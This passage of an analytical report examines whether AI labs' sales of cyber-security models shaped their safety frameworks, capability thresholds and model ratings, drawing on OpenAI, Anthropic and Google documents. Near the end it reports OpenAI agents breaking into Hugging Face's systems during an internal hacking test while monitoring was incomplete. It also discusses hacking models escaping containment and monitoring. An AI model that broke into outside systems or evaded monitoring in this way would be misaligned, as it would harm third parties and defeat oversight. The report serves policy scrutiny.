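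The two models differ far more in how often they refuse. OpenAI measured how often each would complete advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits. Sol completed 1.5 percent with its usual safeguards and 2.0 percent through Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0 percent, compared with 57.3 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber.

So a good part of what Red customers buy is permission. The higher price may partly cover the cost of vetting and monitoring them, but OpenAI still charges more per token where it has relaxed a safeguard. OpenAI also wrote that the new model addressed security researchers' complaints about the old model's refusals, which is direct evidence that users' demands helped to loosen a restriction. Those users were approved, and their complaints may well have been justified. But this is evidence about safeguards and access, not about where OpenAI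 set its threshold or how it rated the model.

### The $1 billion pledge

The $1 billion that OpenAI pledged on September 3 is "credit against OpenAI's own products", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*. OpenAI wants recipients to use it within six months, by early March 2027. The pledge is 100 times the $10 million in credits that OpenAI promised when Trusted Access began in February.

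A billion dollars in credits costs OpenAI less than a billion dollars in cash. If serving a dollar's worth of usage cost the company 40 cents (an invented figure), and recipients used the whole sum as free access, it would spend $400 million. It would also lose sales to any recipients who would otherwise have paid. The training and support included in the pledge are more expensive to provide because they take up employees' time, but OpenAI has not broken down the billion by type of help. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* says that registering interest does not guarantee eligibility or funding.

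The pledge probably serves both to win customers and to help defenders. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, announced it to 300 security leaders at the company's headquarters, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026). Many people in such an audience buy security products. A utility that has built its checks around Daybreak by March will have to start paying, find more credits or stop. But a company looking only for future customers would be unlikely to start with rural water systems and volunteer programmers, who have little money to spend. OpenAI had also offered states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits and help before the pledge, after attacks on US water systems. The number of recipients who become paying customers in 2027 will be better evidence of the pledge's purpose than anything in the announcement.

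### How much the business earns

The labs' launch announcements and price lists give prices and customer numbers but no sales figures. In September, OpenAI counted 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces using Daybreak. Forrester, a consultancy that advises buyers, estimates in *OpenAI's Daybreak Promises To Improve AppSec But Introduces A New Pricing Model* that a very large company will spend between $250,000 and $2 million or more on Daybreak in its 2027 financial year for each major collection of code. That would be on top of what the company spends on its existing security tools, which Forrester expects it to keep.

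Forrester's range is plausible at the listed prices. A company that ran the hypothetical scan every week on 200 programs would pay about $620,000 a year through Blue and about $2.1 million through Red. Multiplying the range by 2,000 organisations would be a bad way to estimate revenue, because many approved users are small, some pay with credits, and Forrester had the largest companies in mind. That method gives between $500 million and $4 billion a year, but if only one organisation in ten spent the lower amount, the total would be $50 million.

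A range from $50 million to $4 billion is too wide to show whether security matters much to OpenAI's finances. At the low end, an executive would have little reason to distort a rating to help security sales. Even the labs might struggle to give an exact figure. Codex Security was included in general ChatGPT subscriptions, a bank can use the same account to write software and check it, and security companies build OpenAI's models into their own products. Any published number would depend on how the lab divided up such sales.

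Expected future sales may also matter more than current ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches 'Daybreak' to Help Build Secure By Design Software* quotes an outside commentator who saw Daybreak as an attempt to "own the security developer toolchain". Forrester disagreed, and expected the labs to supply models while established security firms kept the software that tracks and manages flaws. If Forrester is right, the labs would earn money mainly by selling tokens through other companies, which would still reward them for having a model that security firms cannot do without.

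### Gains that do not appear as security sales

On September 10, a week after the pledge, OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) announced an agreement with the US government's purchasing agency. Federal, state, local and tribal bodies pay no licence fee for ChatGPT, normally $15 per user per month, and get a 50% discount on usage until the end of 2028. About 23 million public employees are eligible. Security is a small part of the offer, but a reputation for protecting public services can only have helped OpenAI make it.

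As part of the sales agreement, OpenAI also announced that it will approve every verified government body for Daybreak Blue, at half price. Those that want Red must apply for it and pay the standard rate. There is a good safety case for giving governments access to Blue, because they run many of the systems that attackers want to reach. But a criminal might steal a login from a small office with poor account security.

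Anthropic has government ties too. The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities* cites a TechTimes report that about six Anthropic engineers work inside the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, adapting Mythos for its operations. If this second-hand report is accurate, Anthropic's strongest hacking model had an influential customer with an interest in attack as well as defence.

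Private customers bring a similar benefit. Forrester lists nine large financial companies as named OpenAI customers, including Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and JPMorganChase, and Anthropic also names several of them. A bank that lets a lab's model search its code for weaknesses has trusted the lab with some of its most sensitive information, and may then find it easier to buy the lab's other products.

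Selling to defenders also gives a lab a reason to keep training stronger models. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. It concluded that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced tools. If defenders must always have a better model than attackers, somebody must always be training the next one. This argument may be correct, but it never gives a lab a reason to stop, and a lab that wanted to continue for financial reasons could make the same argument.

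### What defenders have gained

Defenders have gotten a lot for their money. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update of May 22, reported that the company's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model.

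OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two previously unknown flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Together, the flaws let an attacker corrupt the browser's memory and get past one of its protective barriers. OpenAI reported them to Google, which issued a fix.

These successes have made repair the bottleneck. Anthropic also searches open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded that, as of May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to maintainers and knew of 97 that were patched. By November 2, it had reported 5,087 and knew of 629 patches (Anthropic, 2026). The share known to be patched doubled from 6 to 12 percent, but the number of reported flaws with no known patch tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

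Some of those flaws may not need fixing. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, and maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it. For the rest, Anthropic hired six security firms, which confirmed 94 percent of the 6,376 findings they reviewed. Since Anthropic asks them to review the most serious findings first, the rate could be lower among the roughly 30,000 they have not reviewed. Claude also tends to overrate severity. Of the findings it had rated high or critical and that people had checked by May, 62 percent were that serious.

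In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) complained in June that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding details and asking people to trust it. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold them, since publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers, and the industry usually allows 90 days for a repair. Anthropic's dashboard includes a hash of each finding, which is a short code computed from the details. When Anthropic publishes those details, anyone can recompute the hash to check that nobody has altered them. This answers part of Schneier's complaint, but nobody can use a hash to confirm that a flaw is real while the details are secret.

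Paying customers patch faster because they control their own code. Anthropic reported that companies fixed more than 2,100 flaws with Claude Security in its first three weeks. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reported in June that Codex Security had scanned more than 30,000 codebases and that over 500,000 of its findings had been fixed. That total came from an automatic check. Human reviewers had marked about 70,000 findings as fixed, which is the safer number to rely on.

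For open-source projects, OpenAI pays experts to check each finding and prepare a patch before it reaches a maintainer. OpenAI's *Daybreak* reports 858 issues found in 41 projects, 263 patches written and 143 accepted. Maintainers accepted more than half of the patches written, which suggests that expert help is worth the expense. But even with that help, five out of six issues did not yet have an accepted fix.

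Slow repair strengthens the safety case for gated access, because a public model that could rediscover flaws would be more dangerous while thousands of them remain open. A lab that keeps its strongest model for approved customers also earns more from them while the restriction lasts.

### Launch dates

| Date | Company | Launch or change |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Google | Reports a flaw found by Big Sleep |
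| March 2025 | Google | Agrees to buy Wiz |
| October 2025 | Google | Introduces CodeMender |
| October 30, 2025 | OpenAI | Opens Aardvark to selected testers |
| February 5, 2026 | OpenAI | Begins Trusted Access for Cyber |
| February 20, 2026 | Anthropic | Previews Claude Code Security |
| March 6, 2026 | OpenAI | Renames Aardvark Codex Security and widens access |
| Early April 2026 | Anthropic | Starts Project Glasswing with about 50 partners |
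| April 14, 2026 | OpenAI | Releases GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted users |
| About May 1, 2026 | Anthropic | Opens Claude Security in public beta |
| May 11, 2026 | OpenAI | Launches Daybreak |
| June 2, 2026 | Anthropic | Expands Glasswing to about 200 organisations |
| June 22, 2026 | OpenAI | Releases the full GPT-5.5-Cyber and starts a partner programme |
| August 10, 2026 | OpenAI | Introduces Blue, Red and GPT-5.6-Cyber |
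| September 3, 2026 | OpenAI | Pledges $1 billion in subsidised access and support |
| September 10, 2026 | OpenAI | Offers Blue to all verified US government bodies |

OpenAI began testing its models' hacking ability in 2023, about two years before it had a security product, so protecting existing security sales cannot be why it first treated that ability as a risk.

Since then, many of its product launches have come with new models, which is also when it issues its ratings, so matching dates alone do not show that sales influenced a rating. Competition also explains some of the timing, since OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber within two weeks of Glasswing. These explanations would fit less well if a lab relaxed a rule between models, just before launching a product that needed the change.

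On August 10, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6-Cyber to approved customers and said the model had reached the High level but not Critical. It promised a system card "at a later date", so customers could start paying for the model before outsiders could read the full reasons for its rating.

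## What the published safety frameworks say about cyber

OpenAI's safety framework has two cyber thresholds, High and Critical, and Google DeepMind's has one. Anthropic's main safety policy has no cyber threshold, even though the company held Mythos back from the public because of its hacking ability. The companies date each version of these documents, so readers can compare when a document changed with when a security product launched. The reasons for a change are harder to determine, because companies choose which reasons to publish.

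### The current texts

The table compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective July 8, 2026).

| | OpenAI, High | OpenAI, Critical | Google, Cyber Uplift Level 1 | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The line | The model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets | The model writes working zero-day exploits for many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out novel attacks from a broad goal | "Provides sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm "at severe scale" | No cyber threshold |
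| The test | Automated tests with preset pass marks, deeper studies if needed, then overall judgment | The same | "Early warning" tests, with an alert level set below the threshold | None tied to a cyber threshold |
| What crossing it requires | Security controls, and safeguards against misuse before release | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Safeguards, a written safety case and a review before release | Nothing specific to cyber |
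| Who decides | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of its Safety Advisory Group | The same | An unnamed "governance function" | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, for the risks the policy covers |
| Can rivals' conduct relax it? | Yes, on stated conditions | Yes, on the same conditions | Yes, as one factor among several | No cyber rule to relax; for other risks, yes, sometimes with board approval |

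None of the three companies puts a number on hacking skill. OpenAI does put one on the harm it wants to prevent, which it describes as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. But it doesn't specify how likely that harm must be, and Koessler and colleagues want labs to state a limit that covers both severity and likelihood.

Google's February 2025 safety framework set one cyber threshold at help that would cut the cost of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more. The 2026 version dropped that figure. Expected harm is closer to what the public cares about than an attacker's costs are, but it is much harder for an outsider to measure.

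Google may also move its alert level if a model sets off the alert but Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the capability threshold. A badly placed alert should be adjustable, but Google makes this judgment after seeing the test results.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on May 28, 2026 to meet California and EU rules, also sets cyber thresholds, in three tiers. Tier 2 resembles the Preparedness Framework's High threshold but adds that the model gives substantial help to small organisations. Tier 3 repeats the Critical threshold almost word for word, but it sets a far lower bar for harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. An attack that cost $5 billion would meet that bar but fall far short of what the Preparedness Framework counts as severe harm.

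One description of hacking skill seems unlikely to follow from two levels of harm that differ by a factor of hundreds. OpenAI seems to have written the capability threshold first and reused it, which reverses the order that Koessler and colleagues recommend. The threshold may still be right, but neither definition of harm can be used to check whether it is set at the right level.

The consequences also differ between OpenAI's two documents. The legal framework forbids release while the remaining risk is unacceptable, but reaching one of its cyber tiers does not automatically halt development. The promise to halt development appears in the voluntary framework, which OpenAI (2026) calls the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

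Other companies that sell security products also have cyber thresholds. Amazon's February 2025 framework set its threshold at material help, beyond what other public research or tools provide, that would let a moderately skilled person discover valuable flaws and automate attacks on them. Meta's framework, from the same month, described outcomes such as a fully automated break-in at a well-protected company. Meta's strictest response was to stop development, and it applied only to a model that would "uniquely" make such an outcome possible. Microsoft's and xAI's 2025 frameworks also covered cyberattacks.

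### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic's July 2026 policy lists four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one for known kinds and one for new kinds. The third concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily and that might commit sabotage, and the fourth concerns AI that automates research, for now mainly research on AI itself.

In the October 2024 version of its policy, Anthropic named cyber operations as a capability that needed investigation but set no threshold for it. The current policy's changelog covers nine versions since September 2023, and no entry mentions adding or removing a cyber threshold.

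Anthropic's policy is about catastrophic risk, which may partly explain this. The company illustrates such risk with "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and a wave of hacking could close hospitals for weeks without reaching that level. That limit is defensible, but OpenAI and Google both treat cyberattacks as capable of severe harm, and Anthropic's own warnings about Mythos were serious.

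Anthropic deals with cyber in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which California's Senate Bill 53 required. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), Anthropic published it on December 19, 2025, ahead of other major AI companies. Anthropic says it covers cyber offence as well as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The document sorts models' abilities into tiers, including for cyber, while Anthropic's voluntary framework has no cyber threshold.

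The Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold that required Anthropic to keep Mythos from the public in April 2026. To its credit, the company went further than its policy required, and it had reserved the right to take such cautious steps. But the policy also has no cyber rule for ending the restriction. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, reviews major contracts for consistency with it. Without a cyber threshold, the officer has little basis for finding a contract to supply a hacking model inconsistent with the policy.

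Anthropic's first policy, which left cyber out, came more than two years before its first security product, so security sales cannot explain the omission. A broader commercial motive could explain it, because Anthropic's main product was general-purpose models that write code, and a threshold for finding flaws in code might have restricted that product.

The continued omission is harder to interpret. Anthropic amended the policy four times between April 2 and July 8, 2026, while it was launching and expanding Project Glasswing. The amendments dealt with biological weapons, automated research and outside review. This is consistent with Anthropic wanting to avoid restrictions on its work with security customers, but also with it having settled the question years earlier and seeing no reason to reopen it.

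### How the consequences changed

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, had four levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. OpenAI promised to release a model only if it scored Medium or below after safeguards, and to continue developing it only if that score was High or below. In April 2025 it dropped the two lower levels and began rating a model's ability separately from its safeguards. OpenAI may now release a model rated High once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

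OpenAI can now release High models, which it could not do before, but the change is smaller than it appears. The 2023 score took safeguards into account, so a model with dangerous skills that reliably refused to use them for attackers could have scored Medium and been released. OpenAI said in 2025 that the lower levels had played no part in its actual work and that reducing risk does not generally require reducing ability. The public did lose a description of how much risk could remain, because reviewers now have to conclude that the risk is sufficiently small rather than that it is Medium.

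Two other clauses in the 2025 text foreshadow OpenAI's security business. One lists "trust-based access", the argument that the people who obtain the model will not use it to cause severe harm, among the arguments that can justify a release. The other lists contributing to "tools for cyberdefense" among OpenAI's responses to a High cyber rating. Selling restricted access to defenders therefore fits the framework both as a safeguard and as a recommended response to a High rating.

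OpenAI wrote those clauses six months before it opened Aardvark to testers and ten months before Trusted Access began. It may already have had products in mind, but the timing fits equally well with safety staff proposing a measure that the company later found it could sell. Either way, outsiders can no longer call Daybreak's growth a departure from the framework.

For a Critical model, the 2025 text requires a halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, which takes less time than building them. But OpenAI also promises elsewhere in the framework to have effective safeguards throughout the model's development, so a fair reading requires both.

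OpenAI expected to revise the framework before it had any Critical model, but it had one before the revision was finished. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that a rewrite was under way, and OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating on September 1. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still described a framework for its new training practices as work in progress.

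OpenAI therefore judged its first Critical model under rules it had meant to replace by then. The new practices it announced in the meantime were mostly stricter. They included closer monitoring of models in training, which OpenAI estimated would use about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. That estimate gives some idea of the size of *D*, the cost of delay and safeguards in the worked example. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for each stage from research to public release.

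Anthropic weakened its promises more openly. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. In May 2025, Anthropic still described version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without sufficient safeguards.

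The rewrite of February 24, 2026 separated what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations alone. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as reinforcing what had worked and adding transparency. The new version does add transparency. For example, Anthropic now has to publish regular reports on its models' risks and explain why it thinks the benefits justify them.

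General competition among labs, the reason Anthropic gives, explains the changes in this version better than security revenue does. Anthropic released it four days after previewing Claude Code Security, and that timing appears to fit the prediction that consequences soften as security revenue grows. But the policy had no cyber threshold to soften, and the rewrite changed the rules for biological weapons and automated research, so security customers gained nothing from it directly. Competition among labs is still a partly commercial reason, and Anthropic admits elsewhere in the policy that safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

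By contrast, Google in April 2026 raised the security it recommends for models that cross its cyber, biological and manipulation thresholds, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. Google has the oldest and largest security business of the three companies, so this is modest evidence against the idea that security revenue leads companies to loosen their rules. However, the change was meant to prevent model theft, which companies already have commercial reasons to do.

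### What a rival's release can change

OpenAI's framework allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the other developer did and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are.

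The clause applies to safeguards, not to the rating. If competition for security customers were affecting OpenAI's decisions in this way, the company could keep rating its models High while protecting them less. Requiring a lab to be slightly more careful than its least careful competitor also guarantees little if that competitor's protections are poor.

Rivals' models can also affect OpenAI's decisions about safeguards in a less conspicuous way. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it always considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including rivals' models and how well their makers protect them. OpenAI does not attach a public announcement requirement to this routine step. A strict reader would apply the conditions in the clause on rivals here too, but OpenAI does not explicitly state that they apply.

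Google attaches fewer conditions. When deciding whether a release is acceptable, it considers the abilities and protections of other public models, among other factors. Google reasons that if similar models have few protections, its own release probably adds little risk. It may relax the recommended security for the same reason. Google does not promise to announce such a decision or to stay ahead of rivals, although it writes that many safeguards protect society only if every developer adopts them.

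Anthropic sets the most procedural requirements for using this argument. If a comparison with rivals plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the risk report must be approved by both the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. When the overall risk from the industry is high, Anthropic must also publish an analysis of how it took rivals' capabilities and safeguards into account. It promises to delay a model for safety reasons if it has a clear lead over competitors, but that promise covers only models that can automate AI research, so a lead in hacking ability alone would not trigger it.

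### Baseline drift

When a lab measures uplift against the tools available at the time, widespread sales of hacking tools raise the baseline, so the next model looks less dangerous than it would have before.

Suppose an attacker needs 40 hours to break into a network with 2021 tools, 10 hours with tools now on sale, and 8 hours with a lab's new model (all invented figures). The model saves 80 percent of the work compared with the 2021 tools and 20 percent compared with those now on sale.

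The effect can build up over several releases. A lab might set its threshold at a 50 percent saving in time. If each new model needs three quarters of the time its predecessor needed, the 40 hours become 30, then 22.5, then about 17, then about 13. If the lab sells each model before testing the next, none of the four crosses the threshold, because each saves only 25 percent compared with what is already available. Against a fixed baseline of 40 hours, the third model crosses it with a saving of 58 percent.

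OpenAI's High threshold for cyber refers to "existing bottlenecks" without giving a date. If last year's model already removed a bottleneck, a literal reader could conclude that this year's model removes nothing. OpenAI guards against this in biology, where its High threshold is help for novices "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021".

Another reading is possible. OpenAI also describes abilities, such as automating complete attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, that a model either has or lacks regardless of what else is on the market. And before OpenAI tracks a category of risk, it asks whether the harm would have been impossible with the tools that existed at an earlier date, giving 2021 as an example. The trouble is that a rater could find support for whichever standard they wanted, steady or lenient. The same contrast remains in the 2026 legal framework,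 where OpenAI kept the 2021 baseline for biology in tier 2 but gave no date for the matching cyber tier.

For both risks, Google defines "additional" harm in a footnote as harm beyond "a baseline without generative AI". This baseline still moves as ordinary hacking tools improve, but Google cannot shift it by selling more AI. The standard can still drift when Google decides whether a release is acceptable, because it then takes rivals' public models into account. A model would keep its rating but might face lighter safeguards.

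Amazon's wording lets its threshold drift more than OpenAI's or Google's because it compares a model with other public research or tools. Meta's wording allows the most drift, because once two companies offer models that can break into the same network, neither model uniquely enables the attack. Each company could then cite the other's model to argue that its own falls below the threshold.

A good argument for a moving baseline is that restricting one model achieves less when attackers can already buy something similar. But a moving baseline measures only what one more release adds. It cannot show how dangerous the whole series has become, or whether the lab should have sold the earlier models so widely. A lab could report comparisons with both a moving and a fixed baseline, so readers could see whether a model looked safe because its abilities were limited or because similar models were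 already on sale.

Who can obtain the tools in the baseline also matters. Codex Security and Claude Security use public models, so an attacker might be able to use the same underlying abilities. Daybreak Red and Mythos Preview are only for approved customers, so a lab that counted them among the tools available to criminals would understate the uplift from releasing a similar model to everybody. Restricted sales should leave the baseline for attackers roughly unchanged, provided that the access restrictions work.

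The standard could drift downward even if a rater applied the same wording faithfully every year. A commercial motive could influence the choice of wording or a decision to keep outdated wording, and neither would appear in the records of an individual rating.

### Cyber and biology compared

OpenAI's framework defines its biology threshold more precisely than its cyber threshold, specifying the user (a person with basic technical training), the outcome (a known biological or chemical threat) and the baseline year. But the consequences of a High rating are, if anything, stricter for cyber. OpenAI requires protection against the model's own misbehaviour before it uses a High cyber model widely inside the company, because a skilled hacking model might break out of the systems that contain and monitor it. Its guidelines for High biology contain no such rule. A company concerned mainly with security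 sales would have had little reason to add this requirement, which slows its own staff.

In April 2026, Google added a lower threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, set at significant but less than severe harm. It also added lower thresholds for misalignment and AI research, but not for cyber. Google had been selling security products for years by then. However, it may add other thresholds as its analysis develops, and the gap between biology and cyber widened because the biology rules became stricter. Whether Google later adds a lower cyber threshold would help test for a commercial effect.

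Google recommends the same security level for biological and cyber risks, but for different reasons. A stolen biological model could do great damage because defences are hard to build, but Google thinks the groups who would benefit most are poorly equipped to steal it. States might want a stolen hacking model, but Google expects automated defence and social adaptation to limit the harm, so it thinks stronger security is probably not worth the "costs to innovation". Google would bear some of those costs, but its argument about defence is legitimate and does not depend on who sells the defences.

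Anthropic has the widest gap between its treatment of cyber and of chemical and biological weapons, with no thresholds for cyber and two for the weapons. When it loosened the rest of its policy, it still committed to maintaining or improving its existing protections against known kinds of these weapons, whatever its rivals do.

Dual use accounts for most of this pattern. Restricting hacking ability takes something away from defenders, while few legitimate users need detailed help in making a weapon. If security sales had shaped the texts, the cyber rules should have loosened relative to the biology rules after the products appeared. Google's rules did shift that way in April 2026, when the company added a lower threshold for biology and none for cyber. But this was because the biology rules became stricter, and Google raised its security recommendation for cyber in the same update. OpenAI's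 differences date from April 2025 and Anthropic's from before it had a security product, so security sales are a poor explanation for either. On balance, the texts favour the dual-use explanation, at least for where labs set their thresholds. They are much weaker evidence about ratings and access, because a lab can change its practice in those areas without changing the text.

### A threshold with numbers in it

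METR's example of a measurable threshold is a 50% success rate on attack tasks that take the median expert eight hours. To test a model against it, testers would time a group of experts on a set of attack tasks, keep the tasks that took about eight hours, and count how many of those the model completes.

This threshold is not defined relative to other tools, so it cannot shift as products spread. It also leaves less room for judgment. To avoid a rating, a lab would have to change the number, which everyone would notice, or interfere with the test.

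Such a threshold would still leave room for dispute. With only 40 tasks, a model with a true success rate of 50 percent would usually score anywhere between about 35 and 65 percent by chance, so a lab near the line could rerun the test in the hope of a lower score. With 400 tasks the range shrinks to about 45 to 55 percent, but having one expert attempt each eight-hour task once would take 3,200 hours. The choice of tasks also affects the result, because a model may be good at attacking websites and poor at attacking industrial equipment. The eight-hour task length also doesn't correspond to a particular amount of harm.

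The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, has been slow to supply figures of this kind. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (February 13, 2026) was the first report in its series to address one specific risk, after several on frameworks in general. The report criticizes terms like "meaningful" uplift for leaving too much to each developer, but the thresholds of the Forum's own members have the same problem. A lab could address much of this problem by publishing a measurable trigger for review and keeping its overall judgment for the final rating. It would then have to explain publicly why a model that met the trigger did not deserve the rating.

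### Outside grades

In July 2025 the French nonprofit SaferAI scored AI companies on how they manage risk, based largely on their published frameworks. Anthropic received 35 percent, OpenAI 33, Meta 22, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 18. The same month, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C− in an index that also covered the companies' wider conduct.

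These grades came before the 2026 rewrites and before Anthropic had a security product, so they are best used as a baseline for later comparisons. Anthropic led both lists while its main policy had no cyber threshold. Graders who assess a company's risk management as a whole can reward good procedures for biological weapons and automated research, so a company can score well overall despite a gap in cyber, the one area where Anthropic now has customers to satisfy.

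## How OpenAI rated its models, from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2 Astra

In August 2025, GPT-5 solved 27 percent of OpenAI's capture-the-flag challenges, which are exercises in breaking into a deliberately flawed program to retrieve hidden text. In November, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model built for programming, solved 76 percent of them.

OpenAI rated neither model High for cyber. The challenges are small and self-contained, while the High threshold covers whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, and some of the jump probably came from comparing a general model with a specialist. But in December OpenAI had decided to plan as though each new model might reach High, which left it less freedom to dismiss a strong result later. The commitment was less of a burden than it might seem, because OpenAI announced Trusted Access for Cyber at the same time.

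| Release | Model | Cyber rating |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Below High |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Below High |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High, as a precaution |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | High |
| Summer 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | High |
| September 3, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical |
| September 22, 2026 | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | High |
| November 5, 2026 | GPT-6 Cyber | Critical |
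| November 17, 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Critical |

### The first High rating

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026, and treated it as High as a precaution, because it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold but could not rule it out. To assess High ability, OpenAI used the capture-the-flag challenges and CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can exploit publicly known flaws in web applications. It has since dropped both because newer models score too close to the maximum, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Scores that high can't distinguish a model just over the threshold from one far beyond it.

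In the earlier worked example's terms, OpenAI declared at a low value of *p*. Declaring also cost OpenAI little, because Trusted Access for Cyber opened the same day and customers whose work the new safeguards blocked could apply to have some of the blocks lifted. In March, according to a summary of the *GPT-5.4 System Card*, OpenAI extended the High safeguards to a general-purpose model for the first time. In April, it offered vetted users a version of that model trained to refuse less. A High rating affected what different users could do with these models, but OpenAI still released all of them.

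### The Midas Project's allegation

Within days of the February release, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework. The framework calls for safeguards against a High cyber model's own misbehaviour before OpenAI uses the model widely inside the company. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had gone ahead with GPT-5.3-Codex without them. California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so this was also an accusation of breaking the law.

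OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement to apply when a model had both High cyber ability and the ability to work alone over long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the second. It based this belief on indirect tests and its own experts' judgment, because it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

The Midas Project's reading of the text is the plainer one, because the text applies the requirement to High cyber models regardless of their autonomy. OpenAI may still have described its original intention truthfully, but it explained that intention only when it had a finished model to which the stricter reading would have applied.

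OpenAI rated the model cautiously, and the dispute was over which safeguards the rating required. A lab that wanted credit for caution without the delay might act this way. But the disputed safeguards would mainly have slowed OpenAI's own staff, and omitting them did not obviously help it sell security products. A general rush to release a coding model explains the decision better than security revenue does.

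### Why GPT-5.6 Sol was not Critical

OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 Sol to a small number of companies in a preview, which The Hacker News' *OpenAI Previews GPT-5.6 Sol With Restricted Access and Stronger Cyber Safeguards* described as part of an ongoing engagement with the US government. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI said the model could find flaws and produce pieces of exploits, but could not by itself carry out complete attacks on hardened targets, meaning those with more than ordinary defences. Cyber Security News reported that in tests on Firefox and Chromium (the open-source basis for Google's Chrome), the model found bugs and some of the components of an exploit, but did not assemble a complete one without help.

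This reasoning follows the framework closely. Both conditions for Critical require the model to produce a finished result without human guidance, so a model that does most of the work but needs a person to complete it remains High. That line may be sensible, since far fewer people could misuse a model if they had to finish the work themselves. But a mostly complete exploit would still be very useful to a skilled attacker.

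A failed test is also weaker evidence than a successful one. OpenAI acknowledges in the Astra card that its tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools or more time might bring out more. Astra needed 29 hours for its first successful attack on a browser, so a one-day test would have produced no working attack from Astra either.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during an internal OpenAI hacking test. OpenAI said Astra was not involved, so the incident bears on the ratings of OpenAI's other models. A real break-in is evidence that agents can complete an attack, but a Critical rating requires a novel attack on a hardened target, and one incident does not necessarily meet that standard. On August 7, OpenAI repeated that it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High, and it gave the August version the same rating.

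The rating was defensible under the threshold's wording, but the incident shows that models below Critical could already do real damage when safeguards were inadequate. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in. However, it wrote in August that its internal monitoring had not covered every run in which models used tools. Five months earlier, the Midas Project had complained about OpenAI's protection against misbehaving models inside the company. That complaint concerned another model, so the incident does not prove the allegation, but it makes a narrow reading of the requirement for such protection harder to defend.

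### Astra in August

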